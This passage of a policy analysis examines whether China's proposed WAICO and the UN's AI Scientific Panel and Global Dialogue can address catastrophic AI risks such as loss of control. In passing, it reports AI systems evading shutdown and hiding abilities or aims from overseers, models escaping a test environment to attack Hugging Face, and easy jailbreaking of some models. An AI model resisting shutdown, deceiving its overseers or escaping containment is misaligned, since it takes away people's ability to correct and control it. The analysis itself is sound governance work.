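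The assessment relies heavily on laws, official notices and company documents, so it mostly measures what countries have set up on paper. Only three countries represent the poorest group, and the assessment warns against treating its results as a ranking. The low figures for warnings and incident reports are still informative, because a country can satisfy part of such an indicator just by publishing a rule.

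To close the gap, the writers suggested a common format for incident reports, specialist contact points in different countries, response deadlines and joint exercises. WAICO's Council could assign any of these to a working group. However, the writers addressed their suggestions to international organizations in general, so the report gives much more support for doing this work than for expecting WAICO to do it.

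### How other China analysts described WAICO

Analysts who don't specialize in catastrophic risk have written about WAICO in more detail. Alvin Wang Graylin attended the 2026 conference and, in a collection he wrote with colleagues, called WAICO its main institutional development. He described it as an infrastructure and capacity initiative for the Global South that runs alongside the UN's work but outside the UN.

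Graylin thought China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. But he thought WAICO complements the UN's work in substance, because its plans for training, data and computing power closely match a Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed, and the two could be linked. He favoured engagement over a boycott.

Neither reading covers catastrophic risk in much detail. Graylin found interest in safety cooperation, but it came up separately. Several people he met in Shanghai told him, without his raising it, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, perhaps with a link to the UN. He called this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he encountered. He doesn't name these people, and he met them around a conference, so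 his account is better evidence of what Chinese participants would tell a visitor than of what WAICO will do.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, wrote in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that it might be a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a norm-setting body. On the evidence available in August, it seemed to her mostly an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. She added that WAICO was vague in the same way as other initiatives China had announced in recent years.

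The first announcements support Blablová's description. Xi promised training places, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather-warning system, all of which China could provide without a treaty. But the treaty also gives members a Council where they can propose their own work and vote on it, which bilateral projects lack. If members use the Council, her description will become less accurate.

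Blablová also argued that WAICO could make AI safer in many countries at once if it encouraged stricter testing and wider use of safety standards. She cited studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" than comparable Western ones, meaning that users can bypass their safeguards more easily. These models are spreading because they are cheap and have permissive licences.

This is more concrete than anything MIRI or the World Internet Conference's writers said about WAICO, but it depends on work WAICO hasn't announced. It would also help more against misuse than against loss of control. Because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the testing would have to happen before release.

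Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that WAICO was a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to push the Global South to adopt Chinese technology. She thought China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organizations hadn't been particularly successful, but she found this offer more attractive than most. She wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she believed in it; nine more had signed by November.

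In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19 explained how such influence might work. Institutions gradually shape what governments accept as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He worried that WAICO would make state control of information seem normal. Blablová expected norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

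Both explanations also apply to safety practices. If WAICO trains thousands of officials, they may come to expect the companies that sell to them to test for dangerous abilities if the courses cover such testing, but may not if the courses cover only how to use AI. The course contents are therefore better evidence of WAICO's role in safety than the word "safe" in its statement of purpose.

Even a Chinese centre that works on extreme risks has described WAICO mainly in terms of development. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) helped host the 2025 workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, and MIRI's memo quotes CISS's deputy director on the "existential risks of AI". Yet Tsinghua CISS (2026) introduced a podcast episode about WAICO by emphasizing a stronger voice for the Global South and the 5,000 training places. It listed ways to govern AI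 safety as a subject for discussion, not as one of WAICO's achievements.

### How little safety specialists have written

Concordia AI's 2025 newsletter, the AI Frontiers commentary, MIRI's memo and the main chapters of the November report together contain only about ten sentences on WAICO, most of which report facts about the organization. The only clear negative judgement comes from Elmgren, Singer and Guest, who were judging China's priorities as a whole, and the only positive one covers WAICO together with several other bodies. Other groups that work on frontier risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, may have reached different views, so these texts can't represent the whole field.

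Analysts who gave no opinion on WAICO did not necessarily oppose it. Safety researchers had other urgent subjects in the summer of 2026. Around the time of the founding, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the US and China were preparing for talks on AI. A small organization with a few China specialists could reasonably have given those subjects priority. Some may also have been waiting for WAICO's work programme, as Concordia AI had waited for details a year earlier.

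Researchers who work with Chinese partners have another reason to say little in public. Much of their contact takes place in closed meetings, and they could lose invitations if they openly criticized a project that Xi has personally endorsed. Their silence therefore doesn't imply approval, since a researcher who thinks WAICO is useless and one who hopes to influence it quietly would both publish nothing.

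An analyst can conclude that WAICO is mainly a development body without knowing much about catastrophic risk. Elmgren, Singer and Guest reached that conclusion from the announcement, and Graylin and Blablová later reached it from the organization's plans. A safety specialist could add more by going through the agreement article by article, as Magliveras did for its legal provisions. The specialist could ask, for example, whether the Council could set up a confidential channel for warnings, and whether a company would be allowed to use that channel to report a dangerous ability it discovered in its own model.

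## Does "safety" in China's proposals include loss of control and other catastrophic risks?

Xi Jinping named loss of control as a danger in July 2026, and Chinese officials have also warned about AI-assisted attacks. But nobody has publicly given WAICO the job of preventing either. Chinese regulators have mostly used "safety" to mean information control, cybersecurity and protection against current harms. If WAICO takes up safety, it will probably begin with these issues, and could add biological and chemical misuse more easily than loss of control.

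If WAICO set up a group to test the safety of AI models, it could check whether a chatbot repeats politically banned claims, leaks personal data, helps a novice make a pathogen or resists a shutdown. Chinese officials could call any of these checks safety testing, but only the last two concern catastrophic risk. Analysts who expect the group to run those two will want governments to join, while those who expect it to check for banned claims will worry that governments that join would be helping to spread censorship.

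### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, such as protection from accidents, and security, such as protection from attackers. Paul Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, said that in China it has more often meant public safety and social stability than loss of control or cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Concordia AI noted that a Communist Party meeting in 2024 made oversight of AI *anquan* a national priority and grouped it with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. That grouping could include catastrophic risks from AI, but it could also include many other risks.

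Translators have to pick an English word each time. These are four examples from the official bilingual text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his speech at WAIC:

| Literal sense of the Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|
| How to guarantee *anquan*? | "How to ensure security" |
| Ensure *anquan* and controllability | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |
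| Give equal weight to development and *anquan* | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| *Anquan*, reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |

In the third example, the translation changes the meaning. Xi told his Chinese audience that development and *anquan* are equally important, but English readers learn only that China cares a great deal about safety.

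"Controllable" is just as vague. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, pointed out in DigiChina's forum on the speech that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) treated an essay's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a sign of concern about loss of control. Because "controllable" can have these other meanings, the slogan alone is weak evidence of that concern.

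### Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement

Xi was more specific at WAIC on 17 July 2026. In the second of his four main points, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

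That sentence leaves out who might lose control of what. Since Xi had already asked for AI to stay under human control, he most likely meant people losing control of AI. Arcesati called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In January he had warned a Politburo study session about loss of control, but he was discussing future technologies in general. At the 2025 conference, the warning had come from Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI, according to Concordia AI.

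Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was probably complaining about American technology restrictions, but a government could cite this statement, or the founding agreement's promise of non-discrimination, to oppose limits on a dangerous model.

He brought up WAICO much later, in a passage about what China provides to the world. He said it would promote AI "development and governance", but didn't connect it with early warning or loss of control, and went straight on to training places and regional cooperation centres.

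The conference also issued a Chair's Statement with fifteen points, which appears in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) dates it to 17 July, the first of the conference's four days. The hosts had therefore probably written it before most of the discussions took place, so it is better evidence of China's position than of what the participants agreed. Four consecutive points deal mainly with security:

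- Point 7 repeats much of Xi's list, including early warning, emergency response and human control.
- Point 8 asks leading AI companies to develop models "with prudence" and fit them with guardrails. It mentions threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.
- Point 9 covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They should have clear limits on what they may decide, and people should be able to trace what they did.
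- Point 10 proposes global mechanisms for crisis management and emergency response, in a sentence about terrorists, extremists and organized criminals.

None of the four uses the phrase "loss of control", though the limits on agents would help against that risk. The crisis mechanisms are less suited to it, because officials would have to stretch the wording of point 10 to cover a system that escaped its developer without help from criminals.

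The statement's closing paragraph doesn't assign WAICO any of these tasks. It describes an organization that helps the Global South speed up AI development and build capacity in "innovation, application and governance". *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026), an article published by Xinhua, describes WAICO in much the same way. Yao Xu, secretary-general of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, wrote that WAICO would make capacity building a permanent activity, and he expected it to coordinate rules between countries. Those could include safety rules, although he didn't mention any.

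### How analysts read the speech

Triolo was the most enthusiastic. He called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and thought foreigners should therefore take China's growing safety community seriously. A leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". The joke is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it shows that a specialist recognized the concerns.

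Kristy Loke, in the same collection, focused on the two kinds of risk, which she read as internal and external to AI systems. She saw an overlap with Western concerns about misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) and misuse.

Her reading is plausible, but the categories are broader than that. Inventing facts is also an inherent flaw in a model, and regulators can worry about such flaws without having in mind a system that resists its developers. The boundary between the two kinds is also uncertain. The Chinese standards committee TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference's report, the framework separates "endogenous", or inherent, risks from "application" and "derivative" risks. Misuse could belong to the application category, which Xi didn't mention.

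Arcesati was more doubtful. She accepted that "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in a model's design, and that Xi could be more worried about unpredictable systems. But she didn't think the speech clearly showed concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it. The day before the speech, the party's top theory journal had published an essay that seemed to her to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI.

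People could lose that kind of control by leaving too many decisions to AI, even if every system did what they asked. Yao's article contains a similar idea, that AI must not "govern human choice". A WAICO programme based on this idea might teach officials when to overrule a chatbot without covering whether a frontier model could hide its actions from its developer.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote in DigiChina's forum that the prominence of the safety passage in the speech signalled a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", since Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it briefly in a list. She argued that the shift came because Chinese models are now close to the frontier and Beijing needs to address foreign concerns if it wants to lead. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and whether action would follow.

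Xi's motive may matter less for WAICO than it seems. Even if he spoke about loss of control mainly to reassure foreigners, a member government can now quote him when it asks for a working group on the subject, and Chinese diplomats would find it awkward to dismiss the risk as a Western obsession.

Triolo, Loke and MIRI therefore had good reason to treat Xi's closing remark as a serious warning that AI could escape human control. Arcesati's doubts are more useful for predicting what officials will do in response.

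### What regulators and laboratories have worked on

Contacts close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and information control, including keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. Chemical, biological or nuclear misuse received comparatively little attention. Frontier laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with rules they already found burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were starting to take more interest in it.

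Graylin concluded that proposals focused on loss of control were unlikely to make much progress. He expected more from proposals for countries to cooperate against the misuse of AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

His contacts are anonymous, but a published report supports much of what they told him. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released it in November 2025. CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps set China's AI standards and run its safety evaluations. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence scored very high on severity but low on the other two, so CAICT gave it "medium-low priority". Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium.

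This method will tend to rank loss of control low until it is nearly too late for governments to prepare, because dangers from future systems score low on likelihood and maturity however severe they would be. CAICT partly made up for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws and values.

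The three kinds of misuse on Graylin's list don't have equally strong support in these documents:

- On cyberattacks, CAICT has test results. It assessed 15 open-source Chinese coding models and rated two as high risk and nine as medium. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- On chemical weapons, China has already worked with an international body. It co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its arms control white paper of November 2025 warned about AI and dual-use chemicals.
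- On biological weapons, the evidence is thinner. The white paper's biological section doesn't mention AI, and CAICT's report left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks altogether, which surprised Concordia AI.

Chinese regulators' priorities may also be changing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous version of TC260's framework, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. On 10 September 2026, after Graylin's visit to Shanghai, Concordia AI ran a newsletter headline saying that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Later headlines mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Kimi, Moonshot AI's model. Graylin's description of the regulators and laboratories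 may therefore be somewhat out of date.

Even so, the order of priorities looks fairly stable. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference still named misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It said the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained "insufficiently understood". Unlike CAICT, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

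Some ordinary regulation could help with loss of control even if it isn't described that way. TC260's 90-page report on AI agents deals mainly with problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. But Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, both of which an engineer worried about loss of control would ask for.

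### Whose meaning would reach WAICO

Xi's statements would probably determine what China's representatives may discuss at WAICO, while regulators and standards bodies would decide most of the content. Laboratories would have the least direct influence because WAICO's Council consists of governments.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement, and the Foreign Ministry's arms control department led China's first government talks on AI with Britain in May 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. If diplomats also represent China at WAICO, they can cite Xi when they discuss loss of control. But Xi didn't tell them to raise it there, and other members have asked mainly for technology and training.

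WAICO would need specialists to write model tests and teach courses on AI regulation, since diplomats don't usually do that work. The Chinese specialists would probably come from bodies such as CAICT and TC260 and bring the methods those bodies already use in China. It is less clear which agency would direct them. Triolo and Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, discussed on the Sinica Podcast whether AI safety in China belongs to the internet regulator, the economic planning agency or a new agency. The internet regulator would have the most reason to bring content rules to WAICO.

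The laboratories would matter more once WAICO wanted to test unreleased models, because governments can vote for a test but the companies have the models and the engineers who understand them. A company that sees safety only as compliance will probably do the minimum.

WAICO's first safety projects are therefore most likely to be cybersecurity tests and common rules for AI agents. An analyst who worries most about AI-assisted attacks would consider that a reasonable start, but MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, would consider it far too little.

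WAICO's members could also make progress without first agreeing on what *anquan* means. Graylin described a proposal from a conference session on artificial general intelligence, with the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as its precedent. Countries would keep their own rules but share a list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for urgency. If the list included "a model disabled its own monitoring", a government could report such a case without deciding whether it was a safety or a security problem. If the list covered only hacking, data leaks and banned content, the government would have no obvious way to report the case.

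## Can the UN scientific panel and global dialogue handle catastrophic risk?

Governments could also draw up such a list of incidents at the UN, where nearly every country has a seat. The UN Scientific Panel has already told them that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI. But the Panel isn't allowed to recommend policies, and the Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year and can't make binding decisions. The two bodies can help governments understand catastrophic risk and perhaps agree on what to worry about, but to do much more they would need powers that UN members haven't given them.

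### What the General Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) is the resolution that created both bodies and set their rules. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, UN staff can't serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

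The UN had more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries for its scientific panel, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The General Assembly confirmed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. China and the United States each have two members, the maximum for any country. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic risk, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

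The Panel works from existing research. It must give the UN one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it can add shorter thematic briefs. It may therefore report that nobody can reliably control a certain kind of AI agent, but it may not tell governments to ban it. The Panel can consult outside experts informally, but it cannot require companies to share test results.

Guterres promised more than this in February, when he said the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. Achieving human control is work for engineers, and a group that reviews other people's research can only report on whether they have succeeded.

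Both bodies are also barred from addressing military AI. The Panel concluded that it therefore cannot study the military misuse of chemical and biological technology. It can study how AI might help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not how AI might help a state's weapons programme do so, even if both used the same model.

The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and other groups. It meets once a year alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution lists seven topics:

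- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

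Loss of control would fit under safe systems or human oversight. But the sentence that introduces the list gives the whole Dialogue a development purpose, to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. A delegate who thought frontier AI was taking up too much time could cite that sentence.

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue meeting, and their summary is its only product. The co-chairs also choose the main topics, so a sympathetic pair could put loss of control on the agenda without a new resolution. Governments don't have to try to agree on anything until 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that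 review, members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on the same terms.

The resolution gives neither body its own budget. The UN Secretariat has to support them "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which they must make public.

### What the Panel wrote about catastrophic risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report at the start of July, days before the first Dialogue. The table gives a rough count of how much of the 39-page main text deals with each subject. The counts overlap because one page can cover several subjects.

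| Subject | Approximate space | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Development and access | Ten pages | Unequal computing power, skills, health, education, farming, jobs |
| Cyber misuse | Three pages, including a long case study | Models that find and exploit software flaws |
| Loss of control | Mentions on seven or eight pages, mostly a sentence or a bullet point each | Deception, resistance to shutdown, weak oversight |
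| Biological misuse | A few sentences | Falling expertise needed for bioengineered agents |

Most of the remaining pages cover human rights, disinformation, children, languages and the difficulty of measuring what AI can do.

The Panel wrote plainly about loss of control, saying that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions and that some systems have already broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown. Existing oversight doesn't reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or its aims. The Panel also described a feedback loop, in which developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the members thought it makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control.

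The evidence on cyberattacks is the most detailed. In the spring of 2026, new models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The best score on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The Panel noted that defenders can use the same skill to repair software, but warned that it also lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale than human teams.

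The Panel wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the danger. It listed biological misuse among the gaps in the evidence. That may be a fair description of the science, but a health minister would not learn from it which tests or safeguards exist.

Page counts are only weak evidence of dilution, because a short warning in an executive summary can have more influence than ten pages on skills training. This summary includes a warning that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". At least one journalist, Shein, treated catastrophe as the main news in the headline.

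The Panel's plans for future work give more cause for concern about catastrophic risk. The Panel named several possible subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. It didn't name loss of control, cyberattacks or biological misuse. The list is open-ended, and a brief on governance instruments could cover tests for dangerous abilities. But briefs are the Panel's most flexible product, and if the first few keep to the named subjects, they will have been used for other problems.

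### The other report that Bengio chairs

Governments already had a scientific report on AI safety. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, as an interim report. A full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in France. Bengio chairs this series as well, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Frontier-risk analysts, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

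The Panel has a much wider subject than the Safety Report because it must cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. It also has a different kind of authority because the General Assembly appointed its members. On safety, the Panel relied partly on the Safety Report, citing it for the argument that policymakers must often act before they have good evidence, and for the point that assurance about a model's safety depends largely on its developer's goodwill.

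The two reports share a chair and some evidence, so they don't independently confirm each other. Someone who distrusts the Safety Report's account of deceptive models has no new reason to believe it just because the UN Scientific Panel repeats it.

The Panel mainly adds a wider audience. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, reported that the co-chairs described their work as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that don't develop AI. An official in Nairobi or Jakarta can quote a UN document on loss of control without seeming to take Britain's side in an argument between rich countries. That is a gain for legitimacy, as long as specialists keep producing the deeper report. If governments came to see the UN report as a replacement for it, catastrophic risk would become one subject among many instead of the main one.

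### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue was held alongside AI for Good, an annual summit run by the International Telecommunication Union. Under the resolution, it could produce a co-chairs' summary but no binding decision. The Panel presented its findings, so every delegation could hear about loss of control from a UN body.

Graylin and colleagues reported new development initiatives from Geneva, but no comparable step on sharing warnings or testing frontier models. Guterres promoted his proposed Global Fund for AI and said that more than 20 member states had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

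They also reported that the organizers received more than 1,500 submissions, and that most non-government groups ranked safety first while governments gave priority to capacity building. This looks like strong evidence for the concern about dilution, because only governments will hold the consultations in 2027.

This finding is uncertain. Graylin, who wrote that part of the collection, cited no UN document for it and gave no breakdown of the submissions. Groups that choose to write to the UN about AI aren't a representative sample of the public, and many of them may have used "safety" to mean child protection or reliable chatbots. Even if the ranking is accurate, a government that put capacity building first might have put safety a close second.

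The result is still plausible. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) described a similar split in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, eight months before Geneva. They wrote that technologically advanced countries tend to focus on breakthroughs, competition and security risks, while developing countries prioritise access, skills and local uses. Most UN members are developing countries, so a forum with one seat per country will usually lean towards their concerns.

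The Dialogue also has limited time. If each of the UN's 193 member states spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take nearly ten hours, or most of two working days. That would leave little time for a technical discussion of how to recognize a model that behaves well only during tests. The Dialogue is better suited to showing how many governments care about a risk than to working out what to do about it.

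### Consensus and delay

A common objection to UN bodies, that they have to satisfy everyone and so end up stating the obvious, fits the resolution fairly well. The resolution covers seven topics, which give almost every government something to like, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

The objection applies less well to the Panel's report. The Panel's members had full discretion over what to include, and they aimed for broad agreement without expecting each member to endorse every point. By contrast, the UN's climate panel, with which AFP compared the new body, needs governments to approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

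The Panel, which included Chinese, Russian and American scientists, also published several findings that are awkward for powerful governments, including China's. It wrote that developers can do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of open-weight models. Xi promotes open-source AI, and Chinese companies release many open-weight models. The Panel cited a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control. It also complained that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, make decisions about safeguards and release that affect everyone else.

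One preliminary report can't show that the Panel will stay this frank. The General Assembly will appoint new members after three years and can change the terms before then. Still, the evidence so far is that governments weakened the Panel's mandate more than the scientists weakened its findings.

The members also came close to the limit on recommending policy. They wrote that AI agents are a step change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Governments don't have to act on these statements, but they show that the "non-prescriptive" rule still allows fairly pointed advice.

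The criticism that the UN is slow is harder to answer. UN members decided in September 2024 to create the Panel, and its first report came out almost two years later. During that time, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Panel.

Now that the Panel exists, it can work faster. Its members produced their report less than five months after they were confirmed, and they can publish a brief at any time. But the Panel cited research that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly three- to eightfold from one annual report to the next. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face within weeks of the preliminary report, and the next annual report isn't due until the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

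This pace is acceptable for building a common understanding of how AI agents fail, but too slow for an urgent warning, when officials may have only hours to act. The resolution also sets up no confidential channel for companies or governments to share details too dangerous to publish.

At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" for shared rules to arrive by themselves (UN News, 2026). The UN has scheduled the first attempt to agree on priorities, not rules, for 2027.

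### Why the UN suits China

China has supported both UN bodies from early on. A month before the General Assembly settled their terms, China's Action Plan asked for them to start work soon. China also introduced the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity building, which the terms of reference cite in their opening lines. The final terms encourage UN agencies to use the work of both bodies to improve capacity building. That matches what China has asked for, but most developing countries have asked for it too, so it can't be credited to China alone.

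It is harder to establish what China resisted. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so no roll call shows which governments disliked which parts. The drafts do show that the military exclusion became stricter during the talks. In the draft of 24 June 2025, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. The draft of 17 July limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue themselves to that domain.

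The change in the drafts is not evidence that China in particular asked for the tighter wording. That wording would suit China, which also accepted a civilian limit for WAICO, but it would equally suit the United States, Russia and any other government developing military AI.

China's reasons for preferring the UN are easier to see. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the case at length in a report for the World Internet Conference. They noted that only seven of the 193 UN members had taken part in all seven main recent AI governance initiatives, and that 118 had taken part in none. They criticized export controls and rules made by "small cliques", and called for a UN-centred system with sovereign equality as one of its principles.

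These arguments appeal to governments that had no say in the earlier initiatives, and they serve China's interests. American allies would often outnumber China in a small group of advanced economies, but at the UN it can expect many developing countries to share its emphasis on access to technology. China's preference for the UN therefore doesn't by itself show that it wants strong international controls on frontier AI.

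Frontier-risk analysts see Chinese participation as one of the main reasons to use the UN, since many of the companies with important models are in China. Two Chinese scientists helped write a report that treats loss of control as a serious unsolved problem, and Beijing would struggle to dismiss the report as foreign propaganda after supporting the body that produced it.

### A plan for stronger UN powers

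The Panel thought governments, scientists and frontier developers need a more permanent place to talk. It described existing venues, including WAIC and the network of AI safety institutes, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a UN-based platform "one promising option".

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone much further in their November 2025 report, which proposes combining scientific assessment with "tiered dialogue". With the Panel's support, a new mechanism would identify frontier risks, classify them and give early warning. The class of a risk would then determine who discusses it. Technical experts would handle routine risks, specialist organizations would handle those in their own fields, and national representatives or even senior leaders would discuss risks that could affect whole societies.

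Classifying incidents by severity would bring the most dangerous cases to people with the authority to act. This would fix a weakness of the Dialogue, where a model that evades its supervisors is only one of many subjects on the list. The plan cites a scale for rating nuclear accidents as a template. An AI version would need thresholds agreed in advance, because governments would otherwise argue about the rating during the incident.

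The table compares the present UN bodies with what the plan would add.

| Function | Panel and Dialogue today | Addition in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | Public briefs on existing research | A network for disclosing new abilities and safety incidents |
| Agree tests | Discussion of methods | Regular joint tests of frontier models and recognition of one another's results |
| Set limits | None | Requirements for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields; possible conventions |
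| Check compliance | None | Regular public reviews of whether countries keep their commitments |
| Manage crises | None | Joint action to suspend dangerous research or stop a deployment |

The plan covers all five functions of a venue for catastrophic risk, which neither the Action Plan nor WAICO's agreement does. Its proposal to suspend hazardous research is the closest in this debate to what MIRI wants, although the suspension would apply only in emergencies.

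Much of this would need a new mandate, because the Panel may review existing research but has no authority to run joint tests or collect incident reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh seem to have understood this, since they also proposed a stronger platform with a General Assembly mandate. This platform would draw on the UN's digital technology office and could gradually create obligations for member states through international conventions.

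Enforcement is the least developed part of the analysis. In discussing major risks and the UN platform, the analysts didn't explain who would order a halt, how anyone would confirm that it had happened, or what would follow if a government refused. Those are the hardest questions, especially when the company told to halt is based in a powerful country. A system based on sovereign equality would also have difficulty telling a state to shut down one of its own laboratories.

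The plan contains a similar tension over technology. It criticizes export controls as a cause of distrust, but it also calls for international rules on computing power, data and open-source algorithms, and for limits on the spread of technology in an emergency. These positions are compatible if all countries write the rules together, but they would conflict as soon as one government considered a danger urgent and another saw the limits as an attempt to hold back its industry.

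The plan doesn't commit China to anything. As with the conference's 2026 report, everyone in the writing group came from a Chinese institution or the conference, though academics in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia contributed. The plan is good evidence that people close to Chinese policy can discuss emergency halts in public, but it only weakly suggests that Chinese diplomats would vote for them.

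One of the plan's precedents suggests that governments might accept such powers after a disaster. They adopted the convention requiring states to give early notice of a nuclear accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. International bodies can move quickly once a catastrophe has frightened their members, but that would help little if the first catastrophe were an AI system that nobody could shut down.

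The present rules allow a smaller step. The Panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". A few governments could use the New York Dialogue in May 2027 to ask the Panel for a brief on serious incidents with frontier models, including a common way to describe and rank such incidents. The Panel could write it from published evidence, without a new treaty or access to companies' secrets.

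## Can a forum without the United States reduce catastrophic risk?

Such a brief would help governments recognize a serious incident, but it wouldn't oblige an American company to do anything. Several frontier-risk analysts have therefore put talks between Washington and Beijing first. A forum without the United States can still reduce some catastrophic risks, mainly by testing open-weight models and spreading warnings about them. It can't limit the systems that American companies build, and the talks between Washington and Beijing haven't limited them either. So far the two governments have promised to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has explained publicly how that will work.

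### The argument from membership

The case against relying on WAICO or the UN runs roughly like this:

1. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier systems.
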